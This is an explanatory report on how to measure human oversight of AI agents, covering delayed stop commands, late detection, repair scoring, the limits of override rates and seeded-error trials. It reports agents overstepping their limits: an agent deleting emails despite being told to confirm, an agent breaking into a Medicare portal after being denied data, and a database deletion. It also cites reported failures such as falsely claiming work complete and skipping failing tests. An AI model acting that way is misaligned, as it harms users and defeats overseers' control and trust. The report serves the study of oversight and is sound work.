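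Human monitoring cannot prevent harms that are complete within seconds, such as an immediate deletion, a payment that nobody can cancel, a message to the wrong person or the disclosure of a secret. To prevent these, the organisation can withhold the agent's permission, delay the action, or require approval from people who read what they approve. Monitoring can limit harms that build up over minutes or hours, for example when an agent runs up a cloud bill or acts on the emails in an inbox one by one.

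### Stop commands that do not take hold

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, let the open-source agent OpenClaw work on her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages anyway. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and "had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports in an AI-generated summary that hundreds of emails were lost.

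Yue noticed the problem and decided to act while most of the harm was still avoidable, but S failed. Wang and colleagues separate such cases from those in which nobody had a real chance to intervene, because the user's options differ between the two.

When an agent deletes emails one after another, an intervention can come too late for some and in time for the rest. Suppose an agent deletes 40 emails a minute. The user sends a stop command after one minute, and the agent stops five minutes after that. It has deleted 240 emails, 200 of them after the command. Noticing the problem sooner could have saved at most 40 emails, while a stop command that took effect immediately would have saved 200. A team that records only "user intervened, 240 emails lost" might spend its money on a better activity display, which would address the smaller part of the loss.

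According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, which won Yue's trust. Weeks of smooth running are weak evidence that a stop control works, because nobody needs to use it. Testing the control means interrupting the agent mid-task, from the device the user will have at hand, and counting the actions that still go through.

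### Mistakes that surface many steps later

People are sometimes slow to notice a wrong action because it causes no visible trouble until much later. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that led to the failure and the step at which the failure became visible. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 100-step run, that would mean an error at step 18 and a visible problem around step 85, although the two medians need not describe the same run.

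In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the error from the system.

In a simulated software company, for example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking him up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the account still renamed. Anyone who looked in during the last 20 minutes would have seen an agent waiting, which is normal behaviour, and would have had to scroll back to find the action that needed reversing.

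These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them. People had independently marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the fault earlier in 37 of those. This may be reasonable, since the earliest deviation can precede the step whose correction would have saved the run. Most of the tasks were also benchmark questions, so the study measures delay in steps and provides little evidence of how much harm accumulates during that delay. An incident record should date the wrong action from the step where the error entered, because dating it from the symptom makes N look close to zero and the oversight look excellent.

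### Files read in June and reported in September

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending in Australia requested non-public data from a government institute, whose system denied the request. The agent then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of correspondence that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what happened next.

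| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
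| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |

An earlier report, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, dates the breach to 18 June, 84 days before OpenAI's email. The dates differ because early morning on 19 June in Australia was still 18 June in California. Investigators working across time zones should convert every timestamp to one time zone before calculating delays.

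Nobody could undo the disclosure once the agent had read the files, so W was at most about an hour. OpenAI found the breach only through a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected it, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. Because N was 54 days, no improvement in deciding or stopping could have prevented this disclosure.

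For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew of the hole in the portal but did not tell Services Australia, the only party that could close it. Others could use the same route in the meantime. In HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare*, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke says the usual time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation has shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is even roughly right, there was a real risk that someone else would exploit the hole during that month. An incident record should therefore note both when the agent's operator noticed the problem and when someone able to repair the damage found out.

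A long delay does not by itself make an incident serious. OpenAI said the files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the case, including compulsory reporting of such incidents within a set time. HeadTopics notes that the length of that period is still unclear. When the period starts matters as much as its length, because a deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened the 29 days but not the 54 days before them. Shortening those 54 days would have required better detection. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October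 that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. He said this had let OpenAI report another improper access, to the state of New South Wales, within 48 hours.

### How to score repair

When an intervention comes too late to prevent the effect, people may still be able to reverse it. Two numbers describe how well they do:

- share reversed = wrong actions fully reversed within a stated time ÷ all wrong actions that took effect
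- remaining loss = the money, time, data or opportunities that people do not get back, including the cost of the repair

The team should set the time limit before it sees the results, based on when the loss starts to cause harm. In the PocketOS case, an agent deleted the company's database on a Friday, and Railway recovered the data after more than 24 hours but within 72. The share reversed is therefore 0% with a 24-hour limit and 100% with a 72-hour limit. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

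Recovery time also needs a clear starting point. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. But Crane had alerted Cooper on social media within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Crane still had no answer about recovery. The 30-minute figure covers only Railway's work once it began, while the rental companies had to wait from Friday until at least Sunday.

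The recovery did not undo the rental companies' loss. On Saturday, customers came to collect cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The remaining loss needs its own line because an incident can be scored as 100% reversed even when several small businesses had a day of serious disruption.

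The denominator for the share of wrong actions reversed should include actions that nobody could have reversed. Otherwise, an agent that sends ten confidential emails and misplaces one file can score 100% once someone finds the file. The share also doesn't measure how serious the remaining harm is. If people restore 230 of 240 deleted emails within an hour, the share reversed is 96%, but the ten missing emails might include a signed contract.

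Rolling an agent back to an earlier state does not by itself undo its actions. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. They also warn that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Whoever scores a repair should therefore inspect the affected accounts and files, and count any new wrong actions the repair caused.

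### Can agents repair the harm themselves?

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents clean up harm better when they have a model of what people want from a repair. It defines harm recovery as moving a computer from a harmful state to a safe one by a route people would prefer. Someone with malicious software on their computer might want a quick disconnection from the network, a restored backup, or a wiped disk and new passwords.

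To learn these preferences, the researchers had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills said which of two plans they preferred and why. The team derived eight criteria from their answers, including speed, thoroughness, side effects and respect for the user's choices. A larger group then rated 1,130 pairs of plans. They generally favoured fast, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones that would also prevent a recurrence.

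The raters often disagreed, however. For 130 pairs that two people rated independently, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, meaning agreement was little better than chance. Li and colleagues see this as a real difference in values. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, because people were comparing written plans for invented situations in which they had nothing to lose.

Li and colleagues then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on virtual Linux desktops that each begin after the harm has happened. The agent had either 15 or 50 steps to repair it. They compared three versions of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One worked without help. The other two each drafted ten recovery plans and carried out the one picked as best. Another language model picked the plan using the eight criteria in one version, and a small model trained on the 1,130 judgments picked it in the other. People watched pairs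 of complete recoveries and chose the better one in each pair.

The version with the trained model scored 120 points above the unaided agent on a scale like that of chess ratings, which means people would prefer its recovery about 67% of the time. The version with the written criteria scored 75 points above the unaided agent, so people would prefer its recovery about 61% of the time. Both differences were statistically significant, and the advantage was clearest when the agent had only 15 steps.

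The 67% preference compares two recoveries but does not measure how much of the harm either agent undid. Both could leave half the damage in place. In the experiment, the agent is also told that harm has occurred, so N is zero, whereas OpenAI took 54 days to learn of the harm in the Medicare case. Li and colleagues acknowledge that recovery depends on reliable detection and that some damage is irreversible.

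In one of their own tasks, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. In the recovery they describe, the agent deletes the message, checks who has access to the file, shares it in the right channel and tells the people concerned about the error. It has then reversed every action it could, but any colleague who opened the spreadsheet in the meantime still knows what the others earn. To estimate that harm, an evaluator would need the access log for the minutes before the message was deleted.

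## Why the override rate does not measure harm

The override rate is the number of times people reject, stop, change or reverse an agent's actions, divided by the number of actions. A low rate does not imply that the agent rarely goes wrong, as a little algebra shows. An organisation might hope to use the rate as a measure of harm because overrides are much easier to count. Software can log every override, but to find out how much harm a leaked spreadsheet did, an evaluator has to search access logs.

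Let e be the agent's error rate, meaning the share of its actions that are wrong. Let d be the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that people stop or correct before they take effect. Let f be the false-stop rate, the share of correct actions that people stop or reject. Then

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The first term covers the wrong actions people stop, and the second covers the correct actions they stop by mistake. The share of all actions that are wrong and get through is

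e·(1 − d)

Nobody can work this out from the override rate alone, because many combinations of e, d and f produce the same rate. If people override 5% of actions, they may have caught every mistake the agent made, or the other 95% may all have been wrong without anyone noticing.

### Two agents with the same override rate

Suppose two agents each take 1,000 actions. Agent A makes 100 errors, and people override 30 of them along with 20 correct actions. Agent B makes 40 errors, and people override 35 of them along with 15 correct actions. Both agents have an override rate of 5%, but 70 of Agent A's errors get through, compared with 5 of Agent B's.

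Now suppose Agent A's developers add a clearer trace, and people catch 60 of its errors instead of 30.

| Per 1,000 actions | Agent A | Agent B | Agent A with the clearer trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong actions caught | 30 | 35 | 60 |
| Correct actions stopped | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Wrong actions that get through | 70 | 5 | 40 |

The override rate rises from 5% to 8% while the number of uncaught errors falls by 30. A manager who read each override as a failure would conclude that the trace had made the agent worse, and might remove the trace.

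A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. If a new model halves Agent A's errors and people stay as attentive as before, the rate falls to about 3.6% and 35 errors get through. If the model stays the same but people tire of checking and catch only 10 errors and stop 5 correct actions, the rate falls to 1.5%, the lowest in these examples, but 90 errors get through and the agent does the most damage.

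Reviewing the overrides afterwards solves part of the problem, because a reviewer can sort Agent A's 50 overrides into 30 justified and 20 unjustified ones. But the 70 missed errors are among the 950 actions that nobody overrode, so finding them requires auditing those actions.

### Late, trivial and impossible overrides

The equation assumes that every override of a wrong action comes in time. In practice, a log may also include late interventions. If l is the share of wrong actions that people override too late, the recorded rate becomes

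override rate = e·(d + l) + (1 − e)·f

If 10 of the 30 Agent A errors that people overrode had already taken effect, the total that took effect would be 80 instead of 70, but the override rate would still be 5%.

The override rate also gives trivial and serious corrections equal weight. Renaming a badly titled file counts as one override, and so does stopping a payment to the wrong supplier. Irreversible actions are so rare that they barely affect the rate. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude classified the tool calls of agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that share, even if every irreversible action were wrong, catching all of them instead of none would raise the override rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

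The override rate also depends on which actions are counted in the denominator. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, and a person sees 200 of them and overrides 50, the rate is 5% of all actions or 25% of the actions shown. If an update then split each action into two smaller ones and the number of overrides stayed the same, the 5% would fall to 2.5% without any mistakes being prevented. Comparisons therefore need a fixed definition of an action and a fixed rule for which actions people see.

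Agent omission errors don't enter the rate at all, because they leave no action for anyone to override.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic also studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, as they gain experience. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to full auto-approval and can interrupt the agent while it works. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

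Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, supervision becomes better targeted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasizes, in a subheading, that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". On this second reading, experienced users review less, and an increase of four percentage points in interruptions may not make up for all the prompts they no longer read.

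The published rates fit both readings. In the table below, only the numbers of interruptions follow Anthropic's rates. The other numbers are invented, including the rate of one wrong action in every ten turns.

| Per 1,000 turns | New users who read each prompt | New users who approve by habit | Experienced users who auto-approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong actions caught by interrupting | 30 | 30 | 60 |
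| Wrong actions caught at a prompt | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong actions that get through | 20 | 65 | 40 |

Experience doubles the number of errors that get through if new users read their prompts carefully, but reduces it by more than a third if new users approve out of habit.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). A user who stops the agent to test the code themselves has neither caught an error nor made a false stop.

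Turn length may matter too. If people interrupt at a constant rate per minute, turns that last 1.8 times as long would raise the share of interrupted turns from 5% to 9%, with no change in vigilance. The experienced users were also heavy users, who may have supervised the coding agent differently from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day.

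To separate the two readings, researchers would need to know how many wrong actions took effect among new and experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty. If experienced users target their supervision better, they should let through no more errors than new users, and a larger share of their interruptions should stop an error. If they are only reviewing less, more errors should get through, and more of their interruptions should come after the damage is done. Researchers should also count rejections at approval prompts, since a new user can catch an error there without interrupting the agent. Randomly assigning auto-approval to some users would control for differences between heavy users and everyone else.

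Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions probably reflected better work, but the separate measure of success was needed to support that conclusion. Even a success rate does not count harm done while reaching a good result.

### The mistakes people expect to miss

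People can override only the errors they notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they notice serious errors less easily than minor ones. The researchers built a list of failures from user reports, then asked experienced users how serious and how noticeable each one was.

The reports came from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, published between January 2025 and June 2026. The team looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user hadn't expected or wanted. They left out service outages and cases where the agent simply couldn't do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem. One researcher screened each community's posts until finding 15 that described such a failure, and the team drafted categories from these 120 posts. They then used a language model to search larger samples for missing categories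 and added six, for a total of 23. A model-based classifier applied the categories to the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

| Group | Categories | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 3 | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence failure | 4 | 26.8% | The agent departs from a plan the user approved |
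| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% | The agent reports updating a file that it never changed |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 6 | 15.7% | The agent takes a drastic step without asking |
| Social norm violation | 4 | 6.8% | The agent gives a wrong answer with great confidence |
| Exposure of information | 1 | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names and bookings |
| Deceptive optimization | 1 | 1.9% | The agent skips failing tests so that the rest pass |

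The counts are incomplete. On 95 posts that two researchers labelled by hand, the classifier's labels were usually right (precision 0.95), but it found only about two thirds of the failures (recall 0.66). It had already flagged most of those posts, so it may have missed a larger share of the failures in the whole collection. Reddit users also choose what to post about, and coding communities dominate the sample. Mittal and colleagues therefore use the posts to identify kinds of failure, not to estimate how common each kind is.

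The ratings came from 73 people who regularly delegate tasks to agents, nearly half of them software engineers. Each participant read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories. For each category, participants said whether they had experienced such a failure, and rated from 1 to 5 its severity and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

Across the 23 categories, participants generally expected more severe failures to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61). They rated bypassing security controls (4.24) and exposing information (4.14) as the most severe failures. They also thought bypassing security controls would be hard to notice, along with taking consequential actions without permission and falsely reporting work as complete. They rated agents misdescribing their own tools (1.83) and asking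 for unnecessary confirmation (1.93) as the least severe.

If people miss severe errors more often than minor ones, most overrides will correct minor errors. Suppose an agent makes 50 minor errors that cost $5 each and 10 severe errors that cost $500 each. People catch 80% of the minor errors and 20% of the severe ones.

| | Minor errors | Severe errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 50 | 10 | 60 |
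| Caught | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Loss prevented | $200 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Loss from errors that get through | $50 | $4,000 | $4,050 |

People catch 70% of the errors but prevent only 23% of the loss. A display that helped them catch the remaining ten minor errors would add ten overrides and save $50. A display that helped them catch two additional severe errors would add only two overrides but save $1,000. An evaluator who ranked the displays by extra overrides would choose the first, even though the second prevents more loss.

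However, the finding concerns what people expect to notice. Mittal and colleagues did not plant errors in people's work and count how many they caught, as a seeded-error trial would. Part of the correlation may come from how people judge severity. Participants may call a failure severe because they imagine it going unnoticed for a week, even if it would do little harm if someone spotted it at once. The study doesn't provide catch rates, but it gives good reason to measure them separately for severe and minor errors.

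It also found that what users recall unprompted is a poor guide to which failures they have experienced. Before they saw any scenarios, participants described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered just 14 of the 23 categories. When they then read the scenarios, each category was familiar to at least one person from experience. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it beforehand. How often people mentioned a failure unprompted had almost no correlation with how many had experienced it (−0.06), and neither did the ranking of failures on Reddit (0.03). An organisation that counted complaints instead of overrides would have much the same problem. Even the scenario answers leave out failures that people didn't notice, and only one of 14 participants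 reported that an agent had exposed information.

### Separating justified interventions from mistaken ones

One remedy is to replace the override rate with two rates that have different denominators:

- missed intervention rate = wrong actions that nobody stopped in time ÷ all wrong actions
- inappropriate intervention rate = correct actions that people stopped ÷ all correct actions

The missed intervention rate is 1 − d, and the inappropriate intervention rate is f. For Agent A they are 70% and 2.2%, and for Agent B 12.5% and 1.6%. With the clearer trace, Agent A's missed intervention rate falls to 40% and its inappropriate intervention rate stays at 2.2%, so these two rates show an improvement where the override rate appeared to show a deterioration.

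Evaluators need both the share of errors that people miss and the share of correct actions they stop, because a person can reduce the first to zero by rejecting everything or the second to zero by approving everything. Evaluators should also report the number of errors that get through. If an agent makes 500 errors per 1,000 actions and people miss only 10% of them, 50 errors still get through.

Sometimes the agent itself decides to involve a person. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but warned that it may not be stopping at the right moments. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines escalation as an agent referring a decision to a person, and proposes measures of whether agents escalate when they should. Escalation recall is the share of cases requiring escalation in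 which the agent escalated before acting. Escalation precision is the share of escalations in which the person's review changed the outcome or confirmed that the case required approval.

Armesto and Kolb use the example of an agent that rebooks business travel. It may act alone on domestic trips if the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200, and must escalate otherwise. Suppose it handles 100 trips, 20 of which require approval. It escalates 25, including 15 of those 20, and the reviewer leaves the other ten unchanged. Its recall is 75% and its precision 60%. They call the five trips that it should have escalated but booked anyway false autonomy. The ten needless referrals are over-escalation. An override rate would count the five wrongly booked trips only if somebody noticed and reversed them.

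The calculation requires a clear rule for which cases need approval, which is easy to write for fares but much harder for a request to tidy a folder. Precision also counts any change the reviewer makes in the agent's favor, even a change for the worse. Recall measures only whether the agent asked, so it is still 75% if the reviewer approves all 15 trips without reading them. Armesto and Kolb proposed these measures but have not yet tried them on real agents.

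### Scoring the agent before people correct it

Many organisations judge an agent by the finished work, after people have fixed it. In *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), the argument is that this confuses the agent's competence with the diligence of its reviewers. Let r be the share of outputs that are correct before review and c the share of errors that reviewers catch and fix. The share that is correct after review is then

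r + (1 − r)·c

In Azevedo's example, the agent gets about 67% of outputs right (r) and reviewers correct 70% of its errors (c), so 90% of the finished work is correct. He calls this "masking" and measures it by dividing the corrected success rate by the raw one, which gives 1.35 here. A manager who sees only the 90% might decide the agent no longer needs reviewers. Without them, errors would rise from 100 per 1,000 outputs to about 333.

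The same reasoning shows how much review an agent needs. To reach a target success rate p, reviewers have to check at least this share of the outputs:

(p − r) ÷ ((1 − r)·c)

If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors they check, they have to check 85% of its outputs to bring the success rate to 80%. They could not bring it to 90% even by checking every output.

Azevedo tested the theory on simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow. The formulas assume that reviewers stay equally alert however much they have to check, and that they never spoil correct work. Approval fatigue makes the first assumption doubtful, and every false stop violates the second. His practical advice, which depends on neither assumption, is that an organisation should keep the agent's original output, score a sample of it before anyone edits it, and use that score to decide how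 much autonomy to allow. When the agent acts directly, the equivalent is to save every proposed action, including those people rejected, and have someone judge them all by the same standard.

### Adding up the harm

None of these rates covers how much people lost. For that, an evaluator can add three costs:

net harm = unrepaired loss from uncaught errors + cost of false stops + cost of review time

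Unrepaired loss is the loss that remains after any repair, plus the cost of the repair. The sum also includes false stops, because they delay or prevent useful work, and review time, because a transparency feature can reduce errors simply by making people spend more time reading traces.

In the example of the two agents, suppose each uncaught error costs $20, each false stop costs $5, and an hour of review costs $40. People spend five hours supervising each agent, or eight hours with the clearer trace.

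| Cost per 1,000 actions | Agent A | Agent B | Agent A with the clearer trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncaught errors | $1,400 | $100 | $800 |
| False stops | $100 | $75 | $100 |
| Review time | $200 | $200 | $320 |
| Net harm | $1,700 | $375 | $1,220 |

The trace saves $480. If people needed 20 hours to read it, it would save nothing, because the extra review would cost as much as the errors it prevented.

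The average loss per error can mislead when a few errors cause most of the damage. If one of Agent B's five uncaught errors deleted a database and cost $50,000, Agent B would be far worse than Agent A in that period. But when severe errors are this rare, the difference could easily be due to chance. An evaluator should list the largest losses separately and check whether the ranking changes without them.

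Severity ratings are a poor substitute for a record of what people lost. One participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues discarded everything an agent had changed and redid the repair by hand, yet rated the failure only "slightly serious". Asking how many hours the work took would have measured the lost time, which the rating did not.

Some losses, such as a breach of privacy, have no agreed price. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, suggests grading each violation of an agent's authority from 0 to 1 and using the total to reduce a score for its capability:

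score = capability × exp(−β × total severity)

The evaluator chooses β, which sets how heavily violations count. With β at 1, ten violations graded 0.05 each reduce the score by 39%, as does a single violation graded 0.5. Breaking a rule the evaluator has marked as inviolable reduces the score to zero. Ferreira's proposal is theoretical. Scores are comparable only if evaluators use the same grades and β.

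The combined score also mixes harm with usefulness. An agent with a capability of 0.9 and violations totalling 0.5 scores 0.55, higher than a harmless agent with a capability of 0.5. Ferreira advises evaluating capability and violations separately. The graded violations are the useful part for measuring harm, and they can appear on a separate line next to the dollar figure. Completed tasks also need their own line, so that an agent that does nothing does not look harmless.

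### What override rates are still good for

Override rates are easy to collect and available immediately, so they are useful for spotting sudden changes. Suppose people normally override 5% of an agent's 1,000 daily actions. If overrides were independent, the daily count would stay between about 36 and 64 on roughly 95% of days. A count of 90 on the day after a model update would be a good reason to investigate. The cause might be a worse model, a clearer display or a new group of cautious users, and someone would have to read the overridden actions to find out. Real overrides tend to come in clusters, since one session that goes badly can produce a dozen, so a team should base its alert threshold on how much its own counts have varied in the past.

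A sudden fall in the override rate deserves the same attention as a rise. The agent may have improved, but it could also be that an update has hidden the stop button or that people have switched to auto-approval. Managers should not reward a team for lowering the rate, because the easiest way to lower it is to make overriding harder.

Justified overrides also set a minimum for the error rate. If reviewers confirm that 30 of the 50 overrides of Agent A were justified, the agent made at least 30 errors in 1,000 actions. The cases also show what kinds of mistakes people can catch. A breakdown by type of action might show, for example, that half of the justified overrides involve deletions.

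However, the override rate can stay steady while more errors get through. If Agent A's errors rise from 100 to 150 and the share people catch falls from 30% to 20%, people still catch 30. The override rate hardly changes, but uncaught errors rise from 70 to 120.

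## How to test whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Records of everyday use leave out the mistakes that nobody notices. In a seeded-error trial, experimenters place known mistakes in an agent's work and see what people do. Because the experimenters know which actions are wrong, they can measure the catch rate and the false-stop rate.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a clearer trace helps its staff supervise the agent that tidies shared folders. It could run the trial like this:

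1. Copy real folders into a test system, where a missed mistake does no damage. List the wrong actions that would cost the most in practice, such as deleting "budget-old".
2. Script the agent to take some of these actions. Include silent errors, after which every remaining file opens normally and the self-report announces success.
3. Mix the errors with correct work, at a rate close to the agent's real error rate.
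4. Randomly assign people to supervise the agent with the old trace, supervise it with the new trace, or tidy the same folders by hand. The last group shows how many important files people would delete without any help from an agent.
5. For each action, record separately whether the person noticed a problem, whether they corrected it, how long each step took, and how confident they were in the result.

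### Choosing the errors

A seeded error has to be clearly wrong, or the experimenters will count reasonable disagreement as a miss. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers altered 34 ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale, then dropped eight of them from the analysis because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge the video didn't supply.

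The reviewers caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Experimenters can therefore raise or lower the catch rate by choosing more or less obvious errors. To avoid skewing the rate, they can copy mistakes the agent has actually made. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a classroom study of 917 students, planted bugs that were mostly small changes to working code and resembled plausible near misses. It also recorded the bugs the AI produced on its own. If people catch far more of the planted bugs than of the natural ones, the planted bugs are too easy to spot.

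The list should deliberately include silent errors, because they are easy to overlook. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), six participants had a computer-use agent that estimated a youth ticket price when it could not find one. Three noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The list should also include things the agent leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant* (2025), missing steps were the hardest errors for people to detect in flawed chains of reasoning. In the folder task, for example, the agent might not email one of the colleagues.

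### How often the agent should be wrong

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. Miss rates fell as cancerous cells became more common. The students judged still images without any AI, so the figure does not carry over to agents. But a trial in which half of an agent's actions are wrong will probably make people look more vigilant than they are at work.

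A high error rate can also change how much people use the system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Those who saw more errors used it less.

Practice rounds can also affect how many mistakes people catch. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the images people had to label, but varied it in the images that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed them. A practice round with many agent mistakes could likewise make people more watchful in the trial that follows.

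A test can imitate a mostly reliable system by starting with a run of correct work. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

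However, trials with realistic error rates need many actions. If an agent errs once in 50 actions, a trial needs 5,000 actions to include 100 errors. Experimenters who can't run that many can run the trial at two higher error rates, such as 10% and 30%, and check how much the catch rate changes between them.

### Comparing good advice, bad advice and none

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) is a good model for including a comparison group that works without the system. However, it tested an older kind of decision aid, software that shows alerts about medicines, and the person always made the final entry.

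The participants were 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree, who prescribed medicines for nine invented patients. Each case contained one error, such as a harmful dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. A clinical pharmacist independently rated one error as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The researchers chose the other medicines to be unambiguously safe.

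Every student handled three cases with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with no alerts. The incorrect alerts failed to flag the error and warned against a safe medicine instead. Lyell and colleagues randomised which case appeared in which condition, so one unusually hard case could not distort the comparison. They told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and gave them a reference work where they could check every medicine.

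| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine errors that students missed | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Cases in which students withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| All prescribing errors | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Total errors fell by 58.8% with correct alerts and rose by 86.6% with incorrect ones. Students missed 77.8% of errors when the alerts were incorrect and almost half when they worked without alerts, so the incorrect alerts account for a difference of 28.7 percentage points. Without the no-alert condition, the study could not have separated the software's effect from the errors students would have missed anyway.

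The 86.6% figure reflects how the researchers built the cases. Each faulty case included a false warning and omitted a needed one, and the false warnings led to more errors than the missing ones. Compared with no alerts, students withheld a safe medicine 205 more times and missed 118 more genuine errors, but made 46 fewer mistakes of their own. The percentages are a better comparison than these totals, which cover slightly different numbers of cases because the researchers excluded some in which a planned interruption never appeared.

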